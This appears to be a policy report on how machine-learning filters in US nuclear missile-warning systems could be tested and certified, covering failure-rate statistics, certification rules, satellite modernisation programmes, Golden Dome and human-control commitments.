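Suppose a system runs for n days without a serious false alarm. If the chance of one on any given day is p, and the days are independent, the chance of n such days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the largest plausible p to be the value at which a run this long would happen only 5 per cent of the time. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It is called the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, and the table converts it into testing time.

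| Claim | Clean running needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one false alarm a year | 3 years |
| Fewer than one in ten years | 30 years |
| Fewer than one in a century | 300 years |
| Daily chance below one in a million | About 8,200 years |

The last row is less extreme than it may look, because one in a million was also the daily chance of attack in the earlier illustration of a second alarm. If a system gave false alarms ten times as often as that, about ten in every 11 of its alarms would be false.

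The test is also hard for a good system to pass. A system that truly averaged one false alarm every 20 years, half the rate the second row allows, would have a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without one. A single false alarm during the test would extend it from 30 years to about 47.

Testing is too slow to show that safety-critical software in general meets very strict reliability standards. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a typical aircraft standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. They calculated that testing against it would take more than a million years with a single copy of the software, and 114 years with ten thousand copies running side by side. Fixing bugs during testing did not solve the problem. Extending the trend in six experimental programs, they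 estimated that exposing the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Testers tend to find the frequent faults first and then spend longer and longer looking for rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found this pattern in tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

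They also calculated that, for someone with no other information, a system that has run for T years without failing has a T/(T + t) chance of running for another t years without failing. The chance of ten more years without failure is therefore 75 per cent after 30 such years, and 50 per cent after ten.

Running more copies of the system shortens the test only if the copies operate under different conditions. Ten ground stations processing the same satellite data for three years would not provide 30 years of independent evidence, because an unusual cloud would cause errors at all ten at the same time.

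Testing a system for missed attacks depends more on the number of launches than on the number of days. Showing that it misses fewer than one launch in 1,000 takes 3,000 launches without a miss. At the five or six real events a month that Sodders reported, that would take about 45 years. A regional war produces launches faster, but 150 missiles fired in one night share the same weather, launch areas and designs, so they count for far fewer than 150 independent trials.

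All these calculations assume that future conditions will resemble the test. An enemy who found a trajectory that the software rejected would choose it deliberately, and a low failure rate in peacetime would then be very weak evidence that the software would detect an attack. Engineers also change the conditions when they update the software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so engineers must run the new version for a long time to be confident in it. If they retrained a filter every year, no version would complete a 30-year test.

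### What simulation and earlier experience add

Simulation can shorten the time needed for testing. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 computers could produce 8,200 years of artificial operation in about three days. Butler and Finelli accepted that this could work for a program that received inputs slowly and that engineers could test quickly. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that very long simulated tests had become feasible. They thought the main doubts now concerned the test itself, such as whether the equipment fed the program the right inputs and whether the method for checking its outputs was reliable.

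Even a small doubt about whether a simulator is complete can outweigh thousands of simulated years. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out something that would cause a false alarm once every ten years. The expected rate is then at least one false alarm every 200 years, however long the simulation runs. A simulator could easily omit something like the sunlight that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983.

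Simulation is very good at finding faults but much weaker as proof that none remain. Engineers can use it to test combinations of cloud, sensor damage and missile type that may not occur for decades, and they learn something about the software from each failure.

Another possible shortcut is to test each sensor system separately and multiply the results. It takes 3,000 days without a false alarm, or just over eight years, to show that a system gives one on fewer than one day in 1,000. If satellites and radars both passed, and their errors were independent, the chance of both giving a false alarm on the same day would be below one in a million. Showing that rate directly would take 8,200 years, so testing the systems separately seems to reduce the time needed to eight years.

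The difficulty is showing that the systems' errors are independent. Butler and Finelli explain that engineers would have to observe how often the systems fail together, which takes as long as testing the combined system. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. In a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. Errors from infrared and radar sensors are more likely to be independent than errors from two such programs, but not if the sensors share AI software.

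A contractor's earlier work can also provide evidence of reliability, but only limited evidence. If a contractor has built eight reliable systems and no failures, and nothing else is known, the usual formula puts the chance that the ninth will also be reliable at nine in ten. That is reasonable grounds for choosing the contractor, but the remaining one-in-ten chance of an unreliable system is far above one in a million. The formula also assumes that the ninth project resembles the others, which is doubtful when a company switches from written rules to a neural network.

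A newer approach, conservative Bayesian inference, combines prior evidence with a record of failure-free operation and gives the worst result consistent with both. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives such worst cases for software that has run without failure. In a simple version, suppose that reviewers start out 90 per cent sure that a program has no fault that could cause a false alarm. After ten years without a false alarm, the chance of one in the next ten years is at most about 3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for someone who began with no information.

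This is a large gain, but it depends on the reviewers' 90 per cent figure. They might reach that figure for a few hundred lines of rules that they could read and check, but they probably could not for a network that has learned from imperfect examples and is bound to misclassify something. *CUBICS* (2026), a study of safety-relevant machine learning, adds that prior probabilities can be subjective and that test evidence may be unrepresentative.

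### What nuclear certification covers

The US Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, revised 2022) sets strict rules for software that handles data used to target, arm, authorise, launch or release a nuclear weapon, to monitor its use or to make it safe. The list does not include software that detects missiles or assesses an attack. This omission probably reflects the purpose of the rules rather than who operates the equipment, because the manual also applies to the Space Force, which runs the warning satellites, until that service publishes its own.

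That purpose is to make sure that a weapon acts only on "human intent", meaning the action of an authorised person. Software that might change a launch signal therefore gets the closest scrutiny. Aircraft mission-planning software is exempt from nuclear design certification because a person later enters the target data into the weapon system. By the same logic, warning software is even further removed from the weapon, because it informs the president, whose decision supplies the intent. The rules protect that decision from corruption on its way to the weapon, but do not cover whether the information behind it was true.

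The methods are still worth borrowing. An independent organisation checks the most critical software for sabotage as well as mistakes. Its management, funding and technical staff are separate from the developer's, and it does not share its test procedures with the developer. It also rebuilds the software from source code and compares the result bit by bit with the delivered version. Only the certified configuration may enter service, and the software must not be able to rewrite its own instructions.

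A learned filter could meet some of these requirements easily. Its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are stored in a file that engineers can freeze and compare. The manual counts data files and external parameters as software if they affect what a weapon system does, so similar rules for warning systems would probably cover the weights and stop the filter from learning while in service. The requirement for intelligible, easily audited source code would be harder to meet, because an inspector could read all the code that runs a neural network and still not know why it rejected a particular track.

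Under the manual, navigation equipment can also avoid one kind of independent review if a weapon combines at least two sources that rely on different phenomena, such as inertial sensors and radar. But the software that merges the sources will probably need the most demanding review. By the same reasoning, software that fuses infrared and radar data in a warning system would deserve the closest review.

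The comparison is limited because launch software can safely stop if something goes wrong. The Air Force treats a failure to pass on an arming signal as a reliability problem, not generally a safety problem. Warning software has no such safe state, because a missed warning could hide an attack and a false one could start a war.

The Air Force gathered more than 80 specialists in 2025 to rewrite the manual. Segura reported in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that the Air Force wanted to keep up with emerging technology and give programmes more flexibility. Her account does not mention AI or a wider scope.

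### How the Pentagon tests warning systems and AI

Warning systems go through operational tests instead, with military crews using the equipment in realistic conditions. Before the formal evaluation of one new ground system for the SBIRS satellites, crews ran it for 14 days and sent it live mission messages for the first time, according to C4ISRNET and Air & Space Forces Magazine. The evaluation lasted from 12 June to 30 August 2016. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, planned a classified report and sent Air Force leaders classified memoranda on cybersecurity problems.

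An 80-day test can show that crews can operate the system and that its messages reach the right places, but it is too short to show that serious false alarms are very rare. Even if none occurred during the test, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on their rate would be one every 27 days.

The next major version was tested by 2019. Testers combined real events with approved simulations and found that it performed well but missed some of its targets. DOT&E also reported that the Air Force could not imitate some emerging threats, which limited what testers could learn. This gap would be more serious with a learned filter, because those threats would probably be missing from its training data too.

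STRATCOM has its own standards for warning messages. In 2005, DOT&E described a test plan for certifying that messages from a new SBIRS sensor met those standards. The standards are not public in any detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether testing against them would reveal the typical faults of machine learning.

The Pentagon also has general guidance on military AI, which covers a very wide range of equipment. In 2020 it adopted principles under which AI systems should have defined uses and be tested throughout their lives, and in December 2024 it issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, announced an overhaul of its policy, guidance and manuals in its *2025 Annual Report*. It wants to use data from contractors' tests and early operational use, and to build diagnostics into software. Continuous data would be useful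 for checking a learned filter, whose performance can drift as conditions change.

Neither set of rules therefore fully covers warning software. The nuclear certification rules are strict but concern weapons, and the test guidance covers AI but was not written with the consequences of a false nuclear warning in mind. Classified rules may fill the gap.

### Proposals for closing the gap

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* is the most specific public proposal. It calls for five defence and nuclear bodies, including US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), to write a common framework for judging AI in nuclear systems. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's digital and AI office would apply it. That office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the US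 arsenal.

Under the framework, evaluators would test AI on data similar to what it will process in service, which may be highly classified. They would observe operators using it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and have specialists attack both the software and the people using it. Oversight would be strictest where a failure could lead directly to escalation. Testing the crew and the software together is the most useful of these ideas, because engineers cannot detect automation bias by testing a model alone.

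The proposal is less helpful on how well a system must perform, because it does not suggest an acceptable rate of false alarms or missed launches, or say what should happen when the evidence cannot establish one. It also concentrates on the faults of generative AI, such as invented content, which matter for a language model that summarises reports but not for a filter that sorts infrared tracks.

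Someone must also have the authority to reject a system, because if several offices each approve one component, none of them may have considered the combined effect. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, notes that responsibility for NC3 remains divided among several organisations even though STRATCOM leads the enterprise. He wants nuclear safety and control to stay non-negotiable during modernisation, whatever its other goals. Shanahan goes further and argues that some evaluations may show a need for outright prohibition.

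Sorting AI uses by how serious their consequences could be is a sensible start, because it reserves the most thorough scrutiny for the tools that need it. A program that finds pages in a maintenance manual should not have to meet the standard for missile warning. But officials may classify a tool by its original purpose and not notice when people begin using its output for more consequential decisions, so the classification needs regular review.

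Running a new system silently beside the old one provides evidence that simulation cannot. The new software processes live data, but crews do not see its output. Engineers can investigate every case in which the two systems disagree, and disagreements are far more common than serious failures. However, silent running is slow, and it cannot expose a mistake that both systems make or show how crews will behave once they see the new output.

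Red-teaming, in which specialists play the enemy, finds weaknesses more quickly. One successful deception proves that a problem exists, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that the system is safe, because a foreign intelligence service may have more time, more skill or a stolen copy of the model. Red-teaming also doesn't produce a failure rate, because the team chooses its cases on purpose.

Neither kind of evidence is much use if the software keeps changing, which is why fixed versions matter. But a fixed filter cannot learn to recognize missiles introduced later. Engineers can train a replacement separately and run it without using its output before switching over. They may not have to discard all the old evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying some confidence from one version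 to the next, provided there are grounds to believe that the change was an improvement.

The same study considers a design with three parts: a "doer" that performs the task, a "checker" that tests whether the output is acceptable, and a fallback that takes over if it isn't. In missile warning, the learned software could be the doer, a short set of rules the checker, and the existing processing the fallback. This limits the damage from faults the checker can detect, but the military has to maintain the old software and crews have to practise using it.

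A safety case combines these measures into a written argument that a system is safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim and a list of the assumptions behind it. For a warning filter, it might include the claim that the filter never hides a bright, fast-moving object, the code that prevents this as evidence, and the assumption that the satellite measures brightness correctly. A reviewer who doubts the assumption then knows what to test. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends the idea with a way to revise the confidence in each claim as the system operates.

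Safety cases can become a formality, because the developer usually wants approval and a long document may conceal a weak argument. The Air Force uses a separate verification organisation that keeps its methods from the developer, which would be a useful safeguard here.

### Old systems were never proved to this standard

Supporters of AI can fairly reply that nobody has shown the existing system to be this reliable. NORAD's computers caused three serious false alarms in seven months of 1979 and 1980. Even if there had been none in the 46 years since, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about one every 15 years. That estimate is generous because it treats the equipment as a single system, though it has changed greatly. A rule that new software must be shown to have a false-alarm rate of no more than one in a million per day would leave in place old software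 that could not pass the same test.

Other industries have faced this problem. Bishop notes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing before use can show that the rate of dangerous failures is below some limit, but in practice that limit is not low enough for systems such as avionics. Aviation authorities have long certified such software based on good engineering practice instead of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this because good practice does not guarantee a low enough failure rate.

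They preferred to design the wider system so that no single program has to be almost perfect. British guidance for nuclear power stations at the time told assessors never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged engineers to add separate protection. Missile warning already has some separate protection in its second type of sensor and its voice calls to the sites.

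A fairer test is whether adding the new software makes the whole system safer. This is easier to meet than an absolute standard, but it is still not simple, as Littlewood and Strigini show with the example of a new alarm system. If the new alarm closely copies the old one, the two are easy to compare. If it gives fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, engineers cannot say whether it is safer until someone decides how bad each kind of error is, which in nuclear warning is a political judgement.

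The old system also has an advantage because its faults have had decades to appear. Engineers have corrected some, and crews can recognize others. A learned system's faults are likely to be unfamiliar, so it could be more dangerous in its first few years even if its failure rate on paper is the same.

### A learned filter for infrared tracks

The filter that the Space Force paid for sorts infrared tracks into real and false. If it can only label or remove tracks that the existing software has already found, it cannot create a false alarm of its own, so engineers do not have to prove the one-in-a-million rate for it. The main danger is that it will cause the crew to miss a real missile.

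In an advisory role, the filter would mark some tracks as probably false but leave them all on the screen. In a year of silent running at the reported rates, it would process about 78,000 tracks, including about 65 real events. That would provide plenty of false tracks to measure how well it recognises them. If it labelled every real event correctly, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate would be just under 5 per cent.

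That is tolerable only if crews catch the filter's mistakes, so engineers would have to test the crews too. They could run 300 exercises in which the filter wrongly dismissed a real missile, mixed in among many ordinary ones, with some at the end of a night shift. If the crews caught all 300, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 1 per cent. Together, the two figures would mean that the filter and crew missed fewer than about one real event in 2,000. This assumes that people find the missiles that confuse the filter no harder than average to recognise. That may well be wrong, so the exercises should concentrate on difficult tracks.

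Along with these results, a reasonable case for advisory use would include a red-team exercise, a frozen version of the system, a record of every label and a switch that lets the crew turn the labels off. The military could put all of this together in two or three years. Approval could also come in stages, with one crew using the labels before the rest. The autonomous-vehicle study describes the same approach for driverless cars, where operators limit risk early and expand use as they build up a clean record.

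Letting the filter hide tracks is very different, because the crew can no longer correct it. Checking a random sample of the hidden tracks is a weak safeguard. If analysts reviewed 3,000 and found no real missile, the upper bound on the share of hidden tracks that were real would be one in 1,000. But the filter would hide about 5,200 tracks a month, so it could still be hiding as many as five of the five or six real events each month. To show that it hid fewer than 1 per cent of real events, analysts would have to review every hidden track for about four and a half years without finding a real one.

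Even that result would mostly concern the short-range missiles and space launches that make up everyday traffic. A 1 per cent bound for intercontinental missiles alone would require about 300 recorded launches. Archives going back to the 1970s may hold that many, but older satellites recorded most of them. In a large attack, the filter would have hundreds of chances to recognise a missile, but it could dismiss every one if they all shared a feature that led the filter to misclassify them.

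Statistics alone therefore could not justify giving the filter this power. A fixed rule could make it safer by sending the crew every track above a certain brightness and acceleration, whatever the filter concluded. The filter would then hide only tracks that looked nothing like a long-range missile, such as a fire that stayed in one place. Engineers could check the rule's code line by line, and perhaps prove mathematically that the filter cannot override it. The proof would not cover the sensor, so the filter could still hide a missile if the satellite measured its brightness wrongly.

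Such a filter would save less work than one with full authority, because the false tracks that most resemble missiles would still reach the crew. To hide those, the filter would have to suppress alerts that the existing rules would have raised. At a minimum, that would require years of complete review in which the filter hid no real launch, tests against missile designs its developers had never seen, and positive evidence from another sensor that no missile was there. A radar with a clear view could provide that evidence by detecting no missile, but the alert should stay on the screen until the radar has had time to detect one.

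## How AI fits into nuclear modernisation

The United States is replacing most of the satellites, ground stations, radios and aircraft it uses for nuclear warning and command, which makes years of test results from the current equipment less useful. The new equipment will largely determine what data AI can use and where it can run. Budgets and oversight reports describe this equipment in some detail but contain very little about AI.

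### The $154 billion estimate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) estimates that the United States will spend $154 billion on NC3 and early warning from 2025 to 2034. Early warning accounts for $78 billion, communications for $41 billion and command and control for $35 billion. Just over half the total, $79 billion, would pay for modernisation, and the rest for running and maintaining the systems.

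The $154 billion is 19 per cent of the $817 billion that the government plans to spend on nuclear forces over the decade. CBO adds $129 billion for likely overruns, for a total of $946 billion, but it does not divide the overruns among individual systems. If NC3 overran at the average rate CBO expects for the Defense Department's nuclear work, it would cost about $175 billion.

Even that estimate may be too low, because CBO based it on plans dated March 2024. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $3.5 billion for space-based missile warning and tracking and counted on another $9.4 billion from a separate 2025 law, according to the Congressional Research Service. CBO's estimate for all early warning averages only $7.8 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the categories may differ and the Pentagon may spread the extra money over several years.

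CBO's cost table has no line for AI, but software spending gives a loose idea of scale. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), four programmes for warning and data-relay satellites report total software costs of 3 to 5 per cent of acquisition cost, and a fifth programme reports 8 to 10 per cent of the cost of its first phase. Any AI in those programmes would account for only part of these amounts, though the military could also buy AI through ground-system or intelligence budgets. Contractors for the second batch of low-orbit tracking satellites do not have to report software costs. The public figures are not enough to estimate AI's share of the $154 billion.

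### The equipment AI would rely on

The table is current as of mid-2026. The costs are not comparable because some cover a whole programme and others a single year's budget request. The totals for the geosynchronous and medium-orbit satellites are calculated from GAO's published software percentages.

| Programme | Purpose | Latest schedule | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-Gen OPIR, two geosynchronous satellites | Replace SBIRS in detecting launches | First launch no earlier than October 2026 | About $6 billion, and rising |
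| Next-Gen OPIR, two polar satellites | Watch the northern hemisphere | Launches in September 2028 and September 2030 | $4.1 billion over two phases |
| Medium-orbit satellites, first 12 | Warn of missiles and track them | Launches in May 2027 and February 2028 | About $2.8 billion |
| Low-orbit tracking and relay satellites | Track missiles, including hypersonic ones, and pass on data | First operational tracking satellites no earlier than May 2026; third batch from 2029 | Nearly $35 billion through 2029 |
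| Warning radars | Confirm and track missiles in flight | Periodic upgrades | No published total found |
| Evolved Strategic SATCOM | Replace today's hardened communications satellites | No current date found | $1.3 billion requested for 2026 |
| E-4C aircraft | Replace the E-4B airborne command post | Flight tests began in 2025 | $1.8 billion requested for 2026 |
| E-130J aircraft | Relay orders to submarines | Current E-6B to fly until 2038 | $1.2 billion requested for 2026 |

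GAO's entries on the warning satellites do not describe an AI role for any of them, but they do show that ordinary software is already causing problems. The subcontractor building the sensor payload for the geosynchronous Next-Gen OPIR satellites reported an overrun of about $340 million, which it attributed to complex software and engineering problems. Tests of the flight software revealed so many anomalies that the subcontractor added testers and worked around the clock. The first satellite was ready in January 2026, four months late, and then had to wait for a place on a crowded launch schedule. Engineers dealing with these software problems and delays have good reason not to add a neural network to the spacecraft.

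AI would be easier to add to FORGE, the new ground software for the missile-warning satellites, than to the satellites themselves. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* listed FORGE in 2021, but GAO's 2026 assessment has entries only for the satellites, so it gives no current cost or date for the part of the programme where AI seems most likely to appear.

The low-orbit system will automate more of the work in space. A newer GAO report with the same title, *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), describes the steps. A processor on each tracking satellite searches the infrared images for possible missiles. It forms two-dimensional tracks, which record an object's position, motion and brightness, and converts them into a standard message. Lasers carry the message to the ground, either directly or through relay satellites. Software there combines the views from several satellites into a three-dimensional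 track. GAO's account of these steps does not mention AI, but separating missiles from clutter looks like a good candidate for it. This is harder from low orbit because the satellite moves so fast over the Earth that the background keeps changing.

The Space Development Agency (SDA), the part of the Space Force that buys these satellites, orders a new batch every two years, and each satellite lasts about five years. GAO found that SDA had overestimated how mature its technology was and had no reliable estimate of lifetime cost. Raytheon, one of the contractors, withdrew from building seven satellites after it discovered how much software they needed. It had not expected, for example, that a satellite cut off from the network would have to keep working without help from the ground.

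The schedule also leaves little time to learn from mistakes. SDA plans the first operational demonstration of its tracking satellites for January 2027, more than a year after it ordered the third batch. If the demonstration exposes a fault in the on-board processing, that fault could already be in the design of two later batches.

Official accounts of the radars, communications satellites and aircraft contain even less about AI. The Missile Defense Agency wants better software for classifying objects at the warning radars, but the Congressional Research Service describes the radars only as "periodically upgraded". Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who leads the Air Force's nuclear staff, reviewed the other programmes in a written statement to a House subcommittee, *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Gebara, 2026). He reported that the military had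 finished moving from 1980s Milstar satellites to their successors in 2025 and that the E-4C's contractor had acquired five aircraft, but he did not mention AI. These programmes matter to AI mainly because they would carry its output, and a president cannot use a better assessment if the presidential aircraft cannot receive it.

### Formats, networks and computers come first

Incompatible formats, one of the obstacles Cotton named in 2024, become a bigger problem as the number of systems grows. If 150 systems each used their own format and each had to exchange data with all the others, engineers would need 22,350 one-way converters. With a common format, they would need 300, one into the format and one out of it for each system. Real systems do not all need to exchange data with one another, but the calculation shows why planners care so much about standards.

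The medium-orbit programme has made the most concrete commitment, with contracts that require government-owned interfaces, common data formats and a common ground framework. Even so, the programme office told GAO that the first 12 satellites have no technical requirement to communicate directly with SDA's. Tracks from the two constellations will probably first be brought together on the ground, so any software that fuses them will have to run there.

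Network capacity limits the data available for training AI as well as for running it. A hypothetical sensor with a million pixels, read once a second at 14 bits each, produces 14 megabits a second, while a track message might need only 1,000 bits. Sending a track message instead of each image would cut traffic by a factor of 14,000, which is valuable when a low-orbit satellite can watch a given area for only about ten minutes. But engineers who want to train a better detector need the original images, including those in which the existing software found nothing. If the satellite discards them, nobody can later find out what the software missed. One compromise would be to store the images around each detection and a random sample of the rest, then send them down when the network is quiet.

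Computing hardware sets another limit. Engineers cannot change the hardware on the medium-orbit satellites after launch, so any model they add later must run on a processor they chose years earlier. The geosynchronous Next-Gen OPIR satellites have an older, non-modular design. Low-orbit satellites wear out quickly, which is expensive but gives designers regular chances to install newer chips in their replacements. Ground computers are the easiest to replace, so if the military adopts machine learning for warning, it will probably start there.

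### Changing systems without a gap

Warning crews have to keep one system running while engineers install the next. The first satellite built for SBIRS went up in 2011, but the Space Force kept the older DSP satellites until September 2026. According to Albon, the last two took part in a military exercise that month before moving to a graveyard orbit. The force had two generations in orbit for 15 years, and with the low-orbit satellites it will always have several.

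Old equipment also provides a fallback if its replacement fails. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled OCX, a long-delayed ground system for controlling GPS satellites. The existing system still worked, so the Space Force could decide to improve it instead. An AI tool that could read only OCX data would have been useless after the cancellation.

Old and new equipment will overlap for even longer in the missile force. Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III, includes new fibre-optic cables and new command equipment at the silos and launch centres. CBO cites officials who think the changeover could take 15 years or more, with some Minuteman missiles still in service in 2050. Throughout that period, commanders will need a single picture of the whole force, although data from half of it may come through modern digital links and data from the other half through equipment designed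 decades earlier.

Running both generations of satellite at once costs money, but it lets engineers record the same launch through each and compare the results. They need this comparison because a filter trained on SBIRS tracks may perform worse on data from a more sensitive satellite, which will include faint objects that SBIRS never detected. At the five or six real events a month that the Space Force reported in 2023, two years of overlap would give them about 130 matched pairs, enough to reveal a large drop in performance but not a rare failure.

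The link between old and new equipment can fail. If a single converter translates all the new satellites' messages for the old warning centre, one error in it could distort every report. Engineers would need to test the converter as carefully as the sensors, although it may attract less attention.

### Shared systems and new ways in

The new satellites will further entangle nuclear and conventional missions. The Space Development Agency (SDA) has already used a satellite to connect ships and aircraft through Link 16, a tactical network that NATO forces use in conventional operations. The same family of relay satellites will carry missile-warning tracks. An enemy in a regional war could jam or attack the relays to disrupt air operations and unintentionally weaken American nuclear warning.

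If an enemy disabled a US warning satellite during a conventional war, Washington might not believe that the effect on nuclear warning was unintended. US officials have said that an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) equipment would be highly escalatory, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI could make a misreading worse if software treated the loss of a warning satellite as a sign of nuclear attack. That rule would be reasonable for a satellite with only a nuclear purpose, but not for one that also supported conventional fighting. Designers can reduce the danger by showing crews which other missions a lost satellite served.

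The shift to digital equipment also gives intruders more to attack. Hays writes that many NC3 components used analogue technology and are only now becoming digital, which brings speed and resilience but also new weaknesses in cyberspace and the radio spectrum. Commercial parts extend the problem to suppliers the military does not control. SDA relies on commercially developed spacecraft to save time, and several contractors have had to modify them heavily. With a machine-learning model, intruders could also target the training data, the file of weights and the computers that prepare updates.

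Programme offices are testing for ordinary cybersecurity weaknesses. Four cybersecurity tests and an exercise on the geosynchronous Next-Gen OPIR satellites produced no significant findings in 2025, according to the office that runs the programme. The polar programme does not plan to adopt "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every user and device each time instead of trusting those already inside. Its managers set its requirements before the Pentagon had a zero-trust standard, and they say strict access controls and separated networks will give similar protection. Neither programme's account covers attacks on machine learning.

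Modernisation also brings substantial gains. Losing one of four large satellites removes a quarter of the fleet, while losing one of the 72 tracking satellites in SDA's third batch removes just over 1 per cent of that batch. Coverage does not fall in exact proportion, but an attacker would find the larger fleet much harder to disable. Digital systems are also easier to repair. SDA plans to fix some weaknesses with software updates, whereas technicians could not repair a satellite in orbit by hand.

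Having many satellites protects a fleet much better against missiles than against bad software. Several companies are building the tracking satellites, each with its own ground software, so one company's mistake should not affect them all. But their tracks pass through a shared ground system at two operations centres, where an intruder or a faulty update could affect data from every satellite at once. Attackers can also use the update channel through which engineers repair a satellite. Installing each change on a few satellites first would slow repairs slightly but give crews a chance to notice a problem while most of the fleet still ran the old version.

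### Golden Dome

Officials have linked AI most directly to the sensors used for nuclear warning in Golden Dome, the planned national missile defence. Senior military leaders see a key role for AI in its command-and-control system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. The window for intercepting a missile may last only minutes or seconds, so the case for automation is stronger in missile defence than in a presidential conference.

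Missile defence and nuclear warning need the same tracks. If engineers install AI to produce tracks quickly enough for interceptors, nuclear warning crews may end up using them too, without anyone having decided to put AI into nuclear warning. A false track that wastes an interceptor in missile defence could contribute to a call to the president if it appeared on a warning display.

The system's purpose brings it closer still to nuclear command. It is meant to defend against "decapitation" and rogue attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation strike aims to kill a country's leaders or destroy their means of command, and NC3 has to survive such a strike. If the defence worked, it could ease the pressure on a president to decide before the warheads landed, but it would give much less time to a president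 who doubted it.

The Pentagon puts Golden Dome's cost at $185 billion and CBO puts it at $1.2 trillion, according to *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026), from the blog Bureaucracy Times. The blog adds that the programme office did not brief CBO until four months after CBO's estimate appeared, so the two estimates may not cover the same system. Even the lower figure exceeds CBO's ten-year estimate for all of NC3. Adding the Golden Dome and nuclear totals could count some satellites twice, because CBO's nuclear estimate leaves out missile defence but includes warning satellites, and Golden Dome may rely on some of the same ones.

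Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. In August, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the programme's leader had appealed to Congress to prioritise its funding. Nine days later, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (Aerospace America, 2026) reported that he had already committed 90% of the available money. Nuclear modernisation could suffer if it came to depend on sensors or command software that Congress then declined to finish funding.

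### Who decides

Official counts of the systems in NC3 differ. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250, while Gebara told Congress that there were over 150, about three-quarters of them managed by the Department of the Air Force. The difference may come from how each counts related equipment, but it makes a complete list of where AI is in use harder to compile.

STRATCOM leads the enterprise but does not buy most of the equipment. This causes difficulty with the low-orbit satellites, for example, because SDA sets their requirements through its own council, outside the Pentagon's usual process. The regional and functional commands have seats on the council. But in GAO's interviews with three commands, including STRATCOM, commands said they could not see how SDA chose requirements or when it would deliver what it had promised.

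This division could hide a common-cause failure. If a satellite contractor, the Missile Defense Agency and the office that buys fusion software all chose products built on the same model, no one would notice without comparing the three contracts. STRATCOM is the obvious candidate to make that comparison, but it would need access to the contractors' technical details and the authority to object.

Congress has tried to make NC3 as a whole easier to track. It created an oversight council for national command systems in the defence law for 2014. Ten years later, it ordered the Pentagon to group NC3 spending into one budget category, a unified major force program, and to assess that budget every year. It also requires an annual assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack. None of these measures, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, requires separate reporting on AI.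 Adding it to the annual budget assessment would be a small change, though officials would first have to agree on which software counts as AI.

### China, Russia, Britain and France

China appears to have the strongest new reason to automate its early warning. Gebara says it is moving towards an "early-warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would launch after detecting an attack but before the warheads arrived. He adds that it has more than 600 warheads, is on course for over 1,000 by 2030, and has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. Missiles in silos are vulnerable, so this posture needs fast and reliable warning. China's simpler command system also gives it an opportunity to automate, but Gebara offers no evidence that its warning system uses AI. He was asking Congress for money, which is a reason to treat his account of the threat with some care.

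Russia claimed in February 2024 to have modernised 95 per cent of its nuclear forces. That figure covers the forces as a whole and gives little information about the software in Russia's warning centres. Russia inherited a large network, so it probably has some of the same problems mixing old and new equipment as the United States.

Britain and France have less need to hurry because they rely on submarines that are hard to find. The French army's language model is for conventional military work, and France has not committed to buying the warning satellites it is considering with Germany. Britain's clearest connection to AI in nuclear warning may come through the United States, if American engineers add a machine-learning classifier to the radar at Fylingdales.

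## What the rules on human control cover

Nuclear-armed governments have repeatedly promised that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Most of the rules behind that promise cover the decision and the order that follows. Few clearly apply to software that selects, compares or summarises warning data before the president hears about an attack.

### "Informing" and "advising"

The broadest American commitment is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. The Congressional Research Service quotes the review's promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Cotton repeated the commitment to senators in March 2025, two months into the Trump administration.

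"Informing" seems to include at least part of the warning chain, since the president learns of an attack through it. In the same testimony, Cotton listed radars, satellites and intelligence sources as the parts of NC3 that provide warning and attack assessment.

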